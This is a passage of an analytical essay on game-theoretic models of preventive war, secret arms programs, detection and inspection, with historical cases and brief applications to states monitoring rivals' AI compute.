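Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, explains this as a general property of games with no predictable equilibrium. A change in one player's payoffs affects how the other player behaves. His example is a driver in a hurry who must decide whether to speed when the police might be patrolling. In equilibrium, a larger fine does not reduce speeding, because the police respond by patrolling less. Predicting that it would reduce speeding mistakenly treats the police as a risk with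 a fixed probability, like the weather.

Similarly, suppose that D cannot detect programs (ps = 0) and that the program's cost, k, doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. T still invests half of the time. But T now has less to gain from investing, so D can attack less often and still keep T indifferent between investing and not investing. The probability of war falls from 75 to 50 percent. A higher cost therefore reduces the risk of war without making T invest less often, until k is so high that T stops investing altogether.

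Lowering D's cost of war, c, can make war slightly less likely but more often mistaken. Suppose the detection rate is 50 percent and c falls from 0.2 to 0.1. T becomes more cautious and invests in 40 percent of cases instead of 67 percent. D therefore detects fewer programs, and the probability of war falls from 67 to 60 percent. But D will now attack on weaker suspicion, so the share of wars that are mistaken doubles from 25 to 50 percent. Debs and Monteiro report a related result for the long-run version of their model, in which more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not building anything.

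Raising the cost of war, c, makes war more likely only while c is below E. In the example, D stops attacking once c reaches 0.4, and the risk of war drops to zero.

These results depend on each side responding exactly to the other's incentives. Researchers who study law enforcement have long found them troubling, because they imply that penalties do not affect the crime rate. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) re-examines this paradox with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population. Police and potential criminals meet repeatedly and can adjust, but two governments may face a decision about preventive war only once, with little chance to learn how the other responds. The exact values of q and r therefore deserve less confidence than the condition for deterrence, which requires only that T compare the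 cost of a program with its expected gain.

### How much better detection helps

With E = 0.4, c = 0.2 and k = 0.1, the outcomes at different levels of signal quality are:

| Signal quality (ps) | T invests (q) | D keeps the peace if it sees nothing (r) | Probability of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
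| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Just below 0.75 | 0.80 | almost 1 | 0.60 | almost 0 |
| 0.75 or higher | 0 | 1 | 0 | no wars |

Debs and Monteiro prove that, in general, better detection makes war possible in fewer situations. They also prove that where war remains possible, it becomes less likely and a smaller share of wars are mistaken. The sizes of these effects depend on the numbers chosen. In this example, raising the detection rate from zero to just under 75 percent lowers the probability of war by only 15 percentage points, while a small further increase lowers it by the remaining 60, to zero.

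Progress is slow at first because better detection also gives D more reasons to attack. When ps is zero, all wars are attacks on suspicion. At 0.50, D attacks on suspicion in a third of all disputes and on evidence in another third. Just below 0.75, attacks on suspicion have almost disappeared, but D finds evidence and attacks in 60 percent of disputes. Up to that point, better monitoring mostly replaces wars based on suspicion with wars based on evidence. This benefits states that are not building anything, since D becomes much less likely to attack them.

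T also invests more often as detection improves, even though it is more likely to be caught, until it suddenly stops investing. When detection is better, seeing nothing reassures D more. If T did not change its behavior, D would stop attacking on suspicion, and investing would become attractive again. T therefore invests more often, until D's suspicion is back at 50 percent. D attacks on suspicion less often than before, which offsets T's higher risk of detection.

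As detection improves, q rises from 0.50 to 0.80, then falls to zero at the threshold where detection is good enough to deter. The rise does not fit neatly with the verbal version of the theory. Debs and Monteiro write that states may be tempted to present their rivals with a fait accompli when investments remain undetected, from which a reader could easily infer that every improvement in detection reduces the temptation. That is true only when comparing poor detection with detection good enough to deter. The formal results are consistent with the rise in q because they concern the probability of war and the share of mistaken wars, not whether T invests less.

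Improving detection without reaching the threshold does not reduce the two governments' combined expected loss. Each war wastes 0.2 and each investment wastes 0.1. With no detection, the expected loss is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.20. Just below the threshold, it is 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.20. The formulas imply that the total always equals c in this range, because the added waste from more investments cancels the savings from fewer wars. People who would have died in the avoided wars still benefit, but the payoffs include only what the two states gain and lose in their bargaining.

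D bears the whole loss. T's expected total is 0.54 at every level of detection in the table, while D's is 1.06 when detection is below the threshold and 1.26 when it is above. D should therefore be willing to sacrifice up to 0.2 of its total for monitoring good enough to deter T, but T has no reason of its own to accept it. In practice, a T that expects to suffer from an attack would gain more from openness than the model allows. Still, the result suggests why a suspected state may ask for something in return before it lets inspectors in.

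The detection rate that D needs is 1 − k/E, so it depends on how much T stands to gain and how much the program costs. If the program cost 0.04 rather than 0.1, D would have to detect 90 percent of programs instead of 75 percent. If it cost 0.2, 50 percent would be enough. D will rarely know these numbers precisely. If D knows only that the cost is between 0.05 and 0.15, the detection rate it needs could be anywhere from 62.5 to 87.5 percent, and a monitoring system with a detection rate in the middle of that range might prevent every war or hardly any.

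T's own statements do not raise ps. Iran has consistently said that its nuclear program is peaceful, and Kocher points out that it would say the same if it were trying to build a weapon. A declaration of AI compute has the same limitation unless D can check for facilities that T left out and find them before they add to T's military power. If inspections raised the chance of detecting a secret data center from 25 to 50 percent and the other numbers in the example stayed the same, the risk of war would fall only from 71 to 67 percent, and T would build in secret more often.

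## How far the hidden-investment result holds

In the two-period game, T has only one chance to build, so it cannot try again after a war. Real programs can restart after an attack, and a weapon that escapes attack can shift the balance of power for decades. Debs and Monteiro therefore also analyze a version of the game with no final period. In this version, a war prevents T from building for N periods, and any capability T acquires lasts forever. They call N the effectiveness of a preventive war.

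Lasting strength makes a secret program more tempting. In the earlier example, T would pay k = 0.1 for a gain of E = 0.4. If the gain recurs in every later period, it is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.8) = 2 today. T now refrains from building only if

(1 − ps)E ≤ (1 − δ)k,

so the detection rate that D needs rises from 75 to 95 percent. Perfect detection still keeps the peace, and better detection still makes wars less likely and less often mistaken.

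### How long a war disarms T

A smaller shift in power shows the effect of N. Suppose the program would raise T's war payoff only from 0.3 to 0.4, so that E = 0.08, and that D detects a quarter of programs. The costs stay at k = 0.1 and c = 0.2. In the two-period game D would tolerate this program, because E is smaller than c. With no final period, D would suffer the loss again and again, and a war would postpone it by N + 1 periods. Attacking a program that D knows to exist is worthwhile when

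E(1 + δ + … + δᴺ) > c.

The left side is 0.195 if N is 2 and 0.236 if N is 3, which gives three possible outcomes:

- If N is 2 or less, a war would achieve too little. T builds and D tolerates it.
- If N is 3 or 4, D would be willing to fight, but it can keep the peace by paying T a little extra in every period not to build.
- If N is 5 or more, no such payment satisfies both states, and war becomes possible.

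Once war is possible, the probabilities in each period in which T could build are:

| Periods without a program after a war (N) | T invests | D attacks if it sees nothing | Probability of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Forever | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

When war is more effective, it is therefore possible in more situations, but it is slightly less likely where it is possible and more often mistaken. As with a lower c in the two-period game, T builds less often, so D discovers fewer programs but attacks on suspicion as often as before. Debs and Monteiro prove that these three effects hold generally in their model.

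### Why patience and concessions may not bring peace

Patience often helps players cooperate in repeated games, because patient players care more about the future gains they would lose by cheating. In the deal that Debs and Monteiro consider, D gives T a fixed amount above its war payoff in every period, and T does not build. If either state sees the other break the deal, both go back to behaving as they would without it.

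For a deal to exist, T has to receive enough to make up for giving up the chance to build undetected. D also has to prefer paying to fighting, although a war would stop T from building for N periods without any payment. When N is 3, T needs at least 0.047 extra per period and D will pay up to 0.054, so a deal exists. When N is 5, D will pay only 0.043, so no deal exists.

More patience can destroy the deal. If both states valued the next period at 90 percent of the present one instead of 80, then with N at 3, T would need 0.062 and D would pay only 0.052. T pays for its program once but benefits from it forever, so a patient T demands more. As both states come to value the future almost as much as the present, a deal requires

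(1 − ps)[wT(1) − wT(0)] ≤ c/(N + 1).

The cost of the program, k, has dropped out, so making the program more expensive would no longer help. Better detection would help, because it reduces what D has to pay. Debs and Monteiro consider only fixed payments, and a more elaborate deal might work where fixed payments fail.

### When arms are ready before D can respond

The peaceful result for visible investments depends on the delay before a new capability is ready. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, study a model without this delay. Two countries choose their arms at the same time, see each other's choices, and then decide whether to fight. War still occurs, even though neither country can hide its arms once it has them.

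In one of their examples, the chance of winning equals a country's share of the two countries' combined arms. Each country values the next period half as much as the present one, and the loser of a war loses all its future resources, half of which go to the winner. If war costs each country more than half of its resources for one period, neither arms and there is peace. If it costs less than an eighth, there is an equilibrium in which both arm and fight immediately, partly to avoid paying for arms in the future. Between those limits, war breaks out at an unpredictable time.

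Peace is unstable in the middle range because arms are expensive. If both countries had large armies and neither wanted to fight, one could save money by cutting its army slightly. But if both had small armies, one could gain by arming heavily and attacking. Each country therefore varies its level of arms unpredictably. A country that arms lightly never attacks but is sometimes attacked, while one that arms heavily may attack a weaker opponent. Some countries choose a medium-sized army only because it deters heavily armed opponents. Jackson and Morelli suggest that this could also describe a world where each country's policy is fixed but differs from other countries' policies.

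Disclosing arms after both countries have chosen them would add nothing here, since both can already see them. Whether one country chooses before the other matters more. Jackson and Morelli explain that Powell had earlier found lasting peace in a model where countries take turns arming, so each must choose a level that will still be enough after the other responds. An announcement might have a similar effect if a country made it before its rival chose and could not change its plans afterward.

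The basic model also rules out bargaining. Adding a chance that the countries can sign a binding settlement makes war less likely overall, but countries choose the highest level of arms more often. Up to a certain chance of settlement, the two effects cancel and total welfare does not change.

In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) consider arms that remain hidden. Two states start with no private information, build up their forces and then bargain. If some level of arms were known to guarantee peace, each state could secretly save the money and still have peace, so neither can be sure that the other has armed. Each state therefore has reason to keep the other uncertain about its forces, even though this can lead to war. Inspections that revealed each side's forces would expose this cheating, but Jackson and Morelli's result suggests that war could still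 follow.

### When an attack may fail

Debs and Monteiro assume that an attack always stops the program. Suppose instead that it works with probability s, and that D detects every investment. In the original two-period example, D expects to gain s × 0.4 from an attack that costs 0.2, so it attacks if s is above 50 percent. T expects to keep (1 − s) × 0.4 from a program that costs 0.1, so the threat of attack deters T only if s is at least 75 percent.

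Between those figures, D is willing to attack and T is willing to build anyway. If attacks work 60 percent of the time, war is certain even with perfect transparency. Poorer detection makes no difference, because D knows T will build whether or not D can see the program. A real government that expected the attack itself to hurt it would be easier to deter, so the dangerous range might be narrower. But hardened or scattered facilities could put a program in this range without hiding it.

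### When the threat does not stop T from building

A threat of attack works only if whoever decides to build cares about it. A leader may want the new weapon for prestige or to hold on to power, or a faction that would suffer little from a war may control the program. If such a T will build in any case, D can treat its rise as exogenous. Suppose that D sees everything, that one T in ten cannot be deterred, and that the threat works on the rest. When E is larger than c, D attacks that one T and leaves the other nine alone, so transparency prevents the mistaken wars but not the war with the T that cannot be deterred.

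The detection rate that D needs also depends on k, the cost of building, and approaches 100 percent as k approaches zero. An investment that pays for itself could have a negative k. If T would profit even after an attack, it would build in full view and D would attack. A data center that serves paying customers may come close to this case, although an early attack that destroyed it would also eliminate most of the profit.

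Whether a higher cost of arming makes war less likely depends on the model. In the two-period game, raising the cost k lowers the probability of war. But in work on outside intervention in conflicts, Meirowitz and Morelli find that raising the cost of arming makes destructive wars more likely. A policy that makes weapons more expensive therefore might not make war less likely.

### Hiding weakness

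Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, study a D that, unlike Debs and Monteiro's, might want to attack a T that it knows is weak. T decides whether to seek advanced weapons and learns privately whether it has succeeded. T then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, and D decides whether to attack. Inspection therefore comes too late to stop the program, and the weapons can protect T.

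T does not know which of three kinds of government D is. A dove never wants to attack, a hawk would attack even an armed T, and an opportunist attacks if it knows that T is unarmed. Suppose D has a 30 percent chance of being a dove, a 10 percent chance of being a hawk and a 60 percent chance of being an opportunist. With full disclosure, an unarmed T faces a 70 percent chance of attack and an armed T only a 10 percent chance. If weapons are cheap enough, T will certainly try to get them.

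Refusing inspections gives T some of the same protection without the expense. An opportunist that cannot tell whether T has weapons may hold back, so T has less need to build them. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove outsiders' doubts because he thought this would encourage an attack.

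In the model, a T with weapons does not reveal them, because there is a small chance that T is a "crazy" type that might share them with terrorists. This type values the weapons more and would be more eager to reveal them, so D would treat the revelation as evidence that T is "crazy" and be more likely to attack.

Baliga and Sjöström find that disclosure is good for D when weapons are so expensive that T would not seek them if it could not hide the result. When weapons cost somewhat less, every kind of D is better off allowing ambiguity, because ambiguity makes T less likely to arm. When they cost even less, ambiguity does less to discourage arming, so some opportunists prefer disclosure. Hawks and doves never do, because they would act the same way whatever the inspectors found.

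T can also lose from ambiguity, because some opportunists will attack an armed T that they would have left alone if they had known it was armed. The choice is even harder with more than one rival. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a country with two rivals, one that tends to attack if the country is weak and one that tends to attack if it is becoming strong. Under some conditions, the country does best to leave both in doubt.

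### Hidden progress

D may know that a program exists without knowing how close it is to success. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) divides a nuclear program into two stages. D would attack at once if it learned that T had reached the second stage, but it prefers to wait while T is in the first. Unless the two states make a deal, T invests whenever it can. D therefore learns nothing new from news of an investment, and only news of progress matters.

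D grows more suspicious the longer it hears nothing. Suppose that in each period T has a 10 percent chance of completing the first stage and a 20 percent chance of completing the second once it gets there. D then puts the chance that T is in the second stage at 8 percent after one period without news, 26 percent after five and 36 percent after ten. The chance never rises above 44 percent, because a program long in the second stage would probably have produced a weapon, which D would notice. If the second stage is at least as hard as the first, D instead becomes nearly certain over time that T has reached it. D attacks once the risk of waiting outweighs what D would lose in a war.

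Bas and Coe call such a war mistaken if T was still in the first stage. This is a looser meaning than Debs and Monteiro's, since T does have a program. Better monitoring of T's progress generally makes mistaken wars less likely, but it usually makes war as a whole more likely because D more often catches T in the second stage. When monitoring starts out poor and D is quick to attack, an improvement can instead make war less likely, because D more often learns that T is still in the first stage and decides to wait, which gives T more time to finish.

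A technical obstacle can also backfire. Making the second stage much harder generally makes D willing to wait longer, and the extra time can help T more than the obstacle slows it. If T disclosed its true progress, it would therefore be safer early in the program and in much greater danger near the end.

### Limited attacks and hidden aims

D has options between full war and doing nothing. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, uses the term "hassling" for limited force that slows a rival's rise and leaves room for bargaining. One example is Israel's 2007 operation in Syria, which combined a cyberattack on air defenses with an airstrike on a reactor. Sabotage of an AI project would be another. Limited attacks can be worthwhile even when their effects are brief. In the long-run example with E = 0.08, an attack that delayed T by only one period would be worthwhile for D if the two sides'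 combined losses from it were less than 0.08.

In Schram's model, D sees how much T is investing, but T does not know exactly how well D can carry out a limited attack. T therefore cannot tell how much it can build before D responds, or whether the response will be a limited attack or a war. Schram shows that becoming better at limited attacks can leave D worse off.

T may become bolder because it expects to lose part of its program rather than fight a war. T might hold back if building 10 percent more raised the risk of war by 10 percent, but go ahead if building 90 percent more raised the risk by the same amount. A public improvement can also make D more predictable, so D can no longer bluff T into thinking that D would go to war. Schram argues that, in a broad class of models, better capabilities for limited attacks can weaken deterrence only in these two ways.

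Schram applies the argument to Iraq, which the United States bombed for four days in 1998 after it turned away weapons inspectors. This may have led Saddam Hussein to expect another limited attack rather than the invasion of 2003. This explanation is hard to distinguish from Baliga and Sjöström's, in which he feared looking weak, but the two have different implications for disclosure. In Schram's model, T's investment is already visible, but D could do harm by disclosing its own information, because advertising how well it can strike may encourage T to build more.

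T's aims may also be hidden. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, a declining state does not know whether a rising state's goals are compatible with its own. If the declining state practices limited containment, a hostile rising state has less reason to fake cooperation, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. This evidence is informative enough to avert preventive war even when the shift in power is large. Rational preventive war occurs only when the declining state already knows that their goals conflict. If D is unsure of T's goals, a complete account of T's investments would not answer the most important question, which is whether those goals are compatible with D's.

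## Revealing capabilities to correct misperception

D may want to attack T over a capability that T does not have. If so, the shift in power that D fears will never happen, and accurate information could be enough to prevent a war. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera goes further, arguing that "anything that makes the world more transparent will reduce the risk of war". IGCC (2011), a research institute at the University of California, links this view to Fearon's argument about missing information and to the many international organizations that exist partly to exchange information. One is the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which tries to build trust between the armed forces of eastern and western Europe.

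### Why T's word is not enough

D discounts what T says about itself, even when it is true, because T may be bluffing to get a better deal. T may also hide how willing it is to fight, to avoid looking like the aggressor.

Fearon illustrates both problems with the crisis of July 1914. On July 21, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Russia meant it, but the German foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid from other governments how strongly Germany supported Austria and pretended to go along with British proposals for a peace conference. This may be why Britain's foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until July 29, when Austria and Germany could no longer easily back down.

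These mistakes were about willingness to fight, which no inspector could have measured. Strength is easier to verify because weapons and factories are physical objects. A state that has no believable way to show its strength may fight to prove it. Fearon suggests that both rising and declining states might do this to show that they are stronger than others think. A verified disclosure could demonstrate that strength without a war.

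Suppose D knows that T has a weapons program but not how large it is. D sees a 60 percent chance that the program is large, in which case D would lose 0.4 by waiting, and a 40 percent chance that it is small, in which case D would lose 0.1. D's expected loss from waiting is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28. This is more than the cost of preventive war, c = 0.2, so D attacks.

T's own assurance that the program is small would not change this. But suppose that inspectors look for the extra factories that a large program would need, and that they would find them 75 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the program is large falls to

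0.6 × 0.25/(0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4) = 0.27.

D's expected loss falls to 0.27 × 0.4 + 0.73 × 0.1 = 0.18, so it keeps the peace. The risk of war drops from 100 to 45 percent, and D never attacks a T whose program is small. But if the inspectors would find fewer than two thirds of large programs, a clean report would not reassure D enough to keep it from attacking.

The example assumes that T chose the size of its program before it expected inspections. If T already expects inspections when it chooses, it will take the risk of detection into account, as in Debs and Monteiro's game. T also has to let the inspectors in. D might take a refusal as a sign of a large program, but T could also refuse because it has other secrets to protect or, like Saddam Hussein, doesn't want to look weak.

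### Spirals of suspicion

Two states that only want to be safe can still frighten each other. In the spiral model, popularized by the political scientist Robert Jervis, T builds weapons because it is afraid. D sees this as a sign of hostility and builds more of its own, which seems to confirm T's fear. Lindley (2006) explains in *Promoting Peace with Information* that poor information makes spirals worse, because states protect themselves by assuming the worst about what they cannot see.

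A buildup is weaker evidence that T is aggressive the more likely a peaceful T would be to arm too. Suppose D initially puts the chance that T is aggressive at 20 percent, and an aggressive T would certainly arm. If D understands that T is afraid, it might expect a peaceful T to arm half the time, so a buildup would raise D's estimate to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33 percent. If D instead assumes that everyone knows D is harmless, it might expect a peaceful T to arm only 10 percent of the time, and the same buildup would raise its estimate to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71 percent.

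Jervis argued that leaders often make this mistake because they know their own intentions are peaceful and assume their rivals know it too. Andrew Kydd later used game theory to study spirals between rational states that are unsure of each other's motives.

Fearon objects that a spiral does not in itself explain why two frightened states cannot clear up their misunderstanding. One answer is that neither can believe the other's assurances. Verified disclosure helps by replacing worst-case guesses with facts. If D learns that T has fewer weapons than expected, D has less reason to build more, and T then has less reason to respond. Disclosure may also show whether T's forces are better suited to attack or defense, although *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that some scholars doubt weapons can be sorted this way.

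### The missile gap

The best-known case of a mistaken fear about capabilities is the American "missile gap". After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the first satellite in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about Soviet missile production. In 1958 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. American satellites began returning photographs of Soviet territory in August 1960. By September 1961 American intelligence had lowered its estimate of Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers.

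Lindley treats the missile gap, and a similar scare about Soviet bombers, as prime examples of how poor information can worsen an arms race. The historian John Lewis Gaddis argues that satellites helped prevent similar panics later. He thinks satellites may matter about as much as nuclear weapons in explaining why the superpowers did not go to war with each other. His claim can't be settled from a single rivalry, but statistical work on satellites and conflict offers a broader test.

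The missile gap is weaker evidence for voluntary disclosure, because the Soviet Union did not disclose anything. The United States found the truth for itself, so it did not have to trust Soviet figures. The mistaken fear of a gap also led the United States to build more missiles rather than attack.

The correction could have created a different danger by showing American leaders that the Soviet force was small and might be easier to destroy. Lindley points out that a state with aggressive aims is less likely to attack if it overestimates its rival. Correcting the overestimate makes war less likely if D is acting out of fear, but may make it more likely if D is looking for an opportunity.

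The superpowers later made it easier to check on each other. According to Lindley, the Soviet Union insisted until mid-1963 that satellite reconnaissance was illegal but had tacitly accepted it by the end of that year, perhaps because its own satellites were improving. Their 1972 arms control agreements barred each side from interfering with the other's means of verification. A 1979 agreement, which the United States never ratified, also banned encrypting the radio signals from missile tests. Rules like these let a state collect evidence itself instead of relying on its rival's declarations.

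### Open Skies

In July 1955, before satellites, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. Lindley believes that Eisenhower wanted to calm tensions for the benefit of both sides. But Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected the United States to gain more. American society was already open, while American spies struggled to get into the Soviet Union. Soviet officials publicly complained that the plan did not go far enough, but they actually rejected it because they saw it as a "Western espionage plot".

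Both views of the proposal were reasonable, because the same photographs could reassure one side and give the other an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that states often use arms control talks to pursue competitive aims. An equal exchange of information can therefore look like a bad deal to the state that has kept more secrets.

President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and the negotiators ran into the same problem. The Western countries wanted to use their superior sensors, while the Soviet Union proposed a shared fleet of aircraft and a central office to process the data. Twenty-five states signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992. It did not take effect until 2002, partly because Russia did not want to allow flights over the war in Chechnya or reveal how far it had declined. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

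Lindley found it hard to tell what effect most of these flights had, but a separate agreement between Hungary and Romania offers clearer evidence. In March 1990 almost 20,000 ethnic Hungarians and Romanians clashed in a Transylvanian town. The next year the two governments worked out the main points of a treaty in three days. The treaty allowed each country to make four eight-hour flights a year over the other's territory, with seven days' notice. A Hungarian negotiator later called the effects "enormous", and the flights received glowing press coverage.

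Lindley thinks the appearance of openness probably mattered as much as the information. Both governments already wanted to calm tensions and attract investors, so the flights may have advertised an improvement in relations more than they caused it.

### Crises and peacekeeping missions

Lindley also studied five crises that the European great powers handled through joint meetings after 1814, and four United Nations (UN) peacekeeping missions. In each case he asked whether an institution gave adversaries new information and whether that information changed what they did.

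The UN was most successful at correcting false rumors during elections in Namibia and Cambodia. Some Cambodians believed that the pencils in polling places contained radio beacons that would reveal their votes to satellites. UN broadcasts and other educational efforts helped calm these fears, and 90 percent of voters took part. Few news sources competed with the UN, and the fears were not deeply held.

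Inspections between Israel and Syria on the Golan Heights added much less, because both countries already knew a lot about each other from their own intelligence services. In Cyprus the problem was distrust. Each side could repair its fortifications but not upgrade them, and each was often so suspicious of the other's construction work that the peacekeepers' reports could not reassure it. Lindley concludes that information helps most when adversaries are misinformed but still willing to change their minds.

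Among the great powers, information often worked by making threats clearer. In a dispute over Poland and Saxony, Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty against Russia and Prussia on January 3, 1815. Britain's foreign secretary told the Russian tsar about it the next day. Faced with stronger opposition than it had expected, Russia made Prussia back down. The disclosure showed Russia how strong the opposing side already was. News that the other side would soon be much stronger could instead have given Russia a reason to fight at once.

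More information can also make a deal harder to reach. After the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbors, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger limited what Israel and Syria learned about each other's demands because he feared that either would walk away if it heard the other's opening position.

Across all these cases, Lindley finds that transparency was moderately helpful and rarely harmful. But peacekeepers usually arrive after both sides have agreed to stop fighting, and none of the cases centered on a rival whose military power was about to surge. They are therefore better evidence on correcting false beliefs in general than on averting preventive war.

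### When the truth is as bad as the fear

Inspectors sometimes find what D feared. D may then attack when it would otherwise have waited, as in the earlier example of a T that proves it will grow. In early 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected a newly discovered uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Lindley reports that the plant was much more extensive than anyone had thought. A clean inspection might not have ended the suspicion either. Later that year the US Central Intelligence Agency told Congress that Iran could use its enrichment technology in secret even with intrusive inspections at Natanz.

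### Strengths that work only in secret

Some capabilities lose their value when a rival learns about them. If T can secretly track D's submarines, for example, revealing this would prompt D to make them quieter. But a capability cannot influence a rival that does not know about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) illustrates the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that would destroy the world if anyone attacked. The machine fails to deter an attack because the Soviet leaders have not yet announced it.

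Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, find that states in a long peacetime competition are more likely to reveal a secret capability if it can be duplicated and if they doubt the rival could counter it. Disclosure may also help the technology spread, a danger that Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*.

The capabilities a state chooses to reveal are therefore unlikely to be representative of everything it has. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how a state can release partial information to make its rivals waste money on countermeasures. D has less reason to suspect such a trick if both states must report the same things on the same dates and inspectors can check for omissions. But these rules would also force T to reveal secrets it may consider essential, so T might refuse to sign or hide the most important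 items.

### Making cooperation believable

Even with a complete inventory of T's capabilities, D would not know how T will use them. As a remedy, *Hedging for Better Bets* proposes limited containment, which gives a hostile T less reason to fake cooperation.

Suppose D believes there is a 60 percent chance that T is hostile. D would lose 0.4 if a hostile T grew and nothing if a friendly T grew. D therefore expects to lose 0.24 if T grows, which is enough to make D attack. If every hostile T pretends to be friendly, D learns nothing from T's cooperation.

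Now suppose that limited containment makes two thirds of hostile states stop pretending to be friendly. If T still cooperates, the chance that it is hostile falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third. D's expected loss falls to 0.13, so D has no reason to attack. D would not attack even if a hostile T's growth would cause it a loss of 0.5, because its expected loss would be only 0.17.

Containment burdens a friendly T as well as a hostile one. It might also fail if a hostile T expected an immediate attack once it showed its aims, since it would then have a strong reason to keep pretending to be friendly.

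*The Uncertainty of Decline*, a doctoral dissertation, describes how D can also learn T's aims by giving up some of its influence in a region. With fewer constraints there, a hostile T is more likely to try to change the regional order. D can then fully contain T if it does so and avoid needless conflict if it doesn't. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, similarly argue that limited conflict can prevent a larger one by making a rising state's assurances credible. Schram had earlier found, less hopefully, that D can weaken deterrence by getting better at using limited force.

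Guest (2026) discusses credible assurances for AI. Some people expect powerful AI to shift the balance of power dramatically toward the United States. Guest notes that this may not be technically possible, but that rivals who expected such a shift might take extreme preventive action. The United States could try to reassure them by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. If a rival has overestimated American AI capabilities, accurate information about them might be enough, but a rival that has estimated them correctly would still need evidence of restraint.

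## When monitoring also shows an attacker where to strike

A state that lets inspectors in to prove its restraint may also reveal information that would help an attacker. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Monitoring has to reveal enough to convince D that T is not arming, but not so much that D would rather use the information against T than keep to the agreement. They argue that this is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their arms, even though limits would save both sides money and could prevent wars.

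### Transparent enough and still safe

Debs and Monteiro treat the quality of D's information as fixed, but Coe and Vaynman let T choose whether to improve it. In each period, D either acts against T or offers it a share of the prize. Acting can mean a war, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms buildup, which the model treats alike. If D makes an offer, T decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. T can then pay k to invest in new arms, but the attempt may fail. D sees a success at once and is more likely to detect a failed attempt if T is open. But openness may also raise D's payoff from war and lower T's, which creates the tradeoff.

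Without a deal, T stays closed and invests, and D either tolerates this or fights. T stays closed to avoid giving D an advantage in a war. It is not trying to hide its program, since D already knows that T will invest.

In a deal, D offers T more than T could get by fighting, and T does not arm. The example with a lasting shift in power can show how much detection such a deal requires. T could get 1.5 out of a total of 5 by fighting now and D could get 3.3, while an armed T could get 4. When each investment costs 0.1 and has a 10 percent chance of success, D would attack if there were no deal.

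By cheating on a deal, T would have a 10 percent chance of gaining 2.5 in the next period. This is worth 0.8 × 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.2 today, or 0.1 after paying for the investment. The most D can offer T for complying is the 0.2 that a war would waste. T loses this reward if its investment succeeds or if D detects it, so at a detection rate of τ its expected loss is

0.8 × 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9τ).

This outweighs the gain from cheating once τ reaches about 58 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If D's spies and satellites are good enough to meet it, T can stay closed.

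If they detect only half of T's investments, T has to let inspectors in, and the deal must also meet a security requirement by giving D at least what D could get by attacking an open T, and T at least what T could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. In the example, a deal can do both only if openness raises D's war payoff by no more than 0.075. Inspections that detect 65 percent of investments would support a deal if they shifted 0.05 of the war payoff from T to D, but not if they shifted 0.1.

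If inspections revealed only whether T was arming, T could always be transparent enough for a deal, even if it could arm quickly and D could respond only slowly. Coe and Vaynman conclude that hidden investment cannot cause war by itself. T hides its investments because D cannot commit not to exploit what inspectors learn, so a commitment problem causes the information problem.

This conclusion assumes that enough access would make detection certain. Inspectors who could go anywhere might still be unable to tell a permitted activity from a forbidden one, and frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain. Coe and Vaynman also assume that inspections never reveal information that helps T, because T would already have disclosed it. But Fearon's work suggests that D may not believe such information until inspectors confirm it.

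The tradeoff is more severe when inspectors need to visit many places and when those places contain other secrets. Factories that make nuclear material are large and few. Turning the material into a weapon takes less space, and a state with many military bases could do it at any of them. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have gathered information for a later attack.

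### The great powers between the world wars

The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one before long from some source. The Admiralty thought spies would notice large violations of the tonnage limits, though they could miss small ones.

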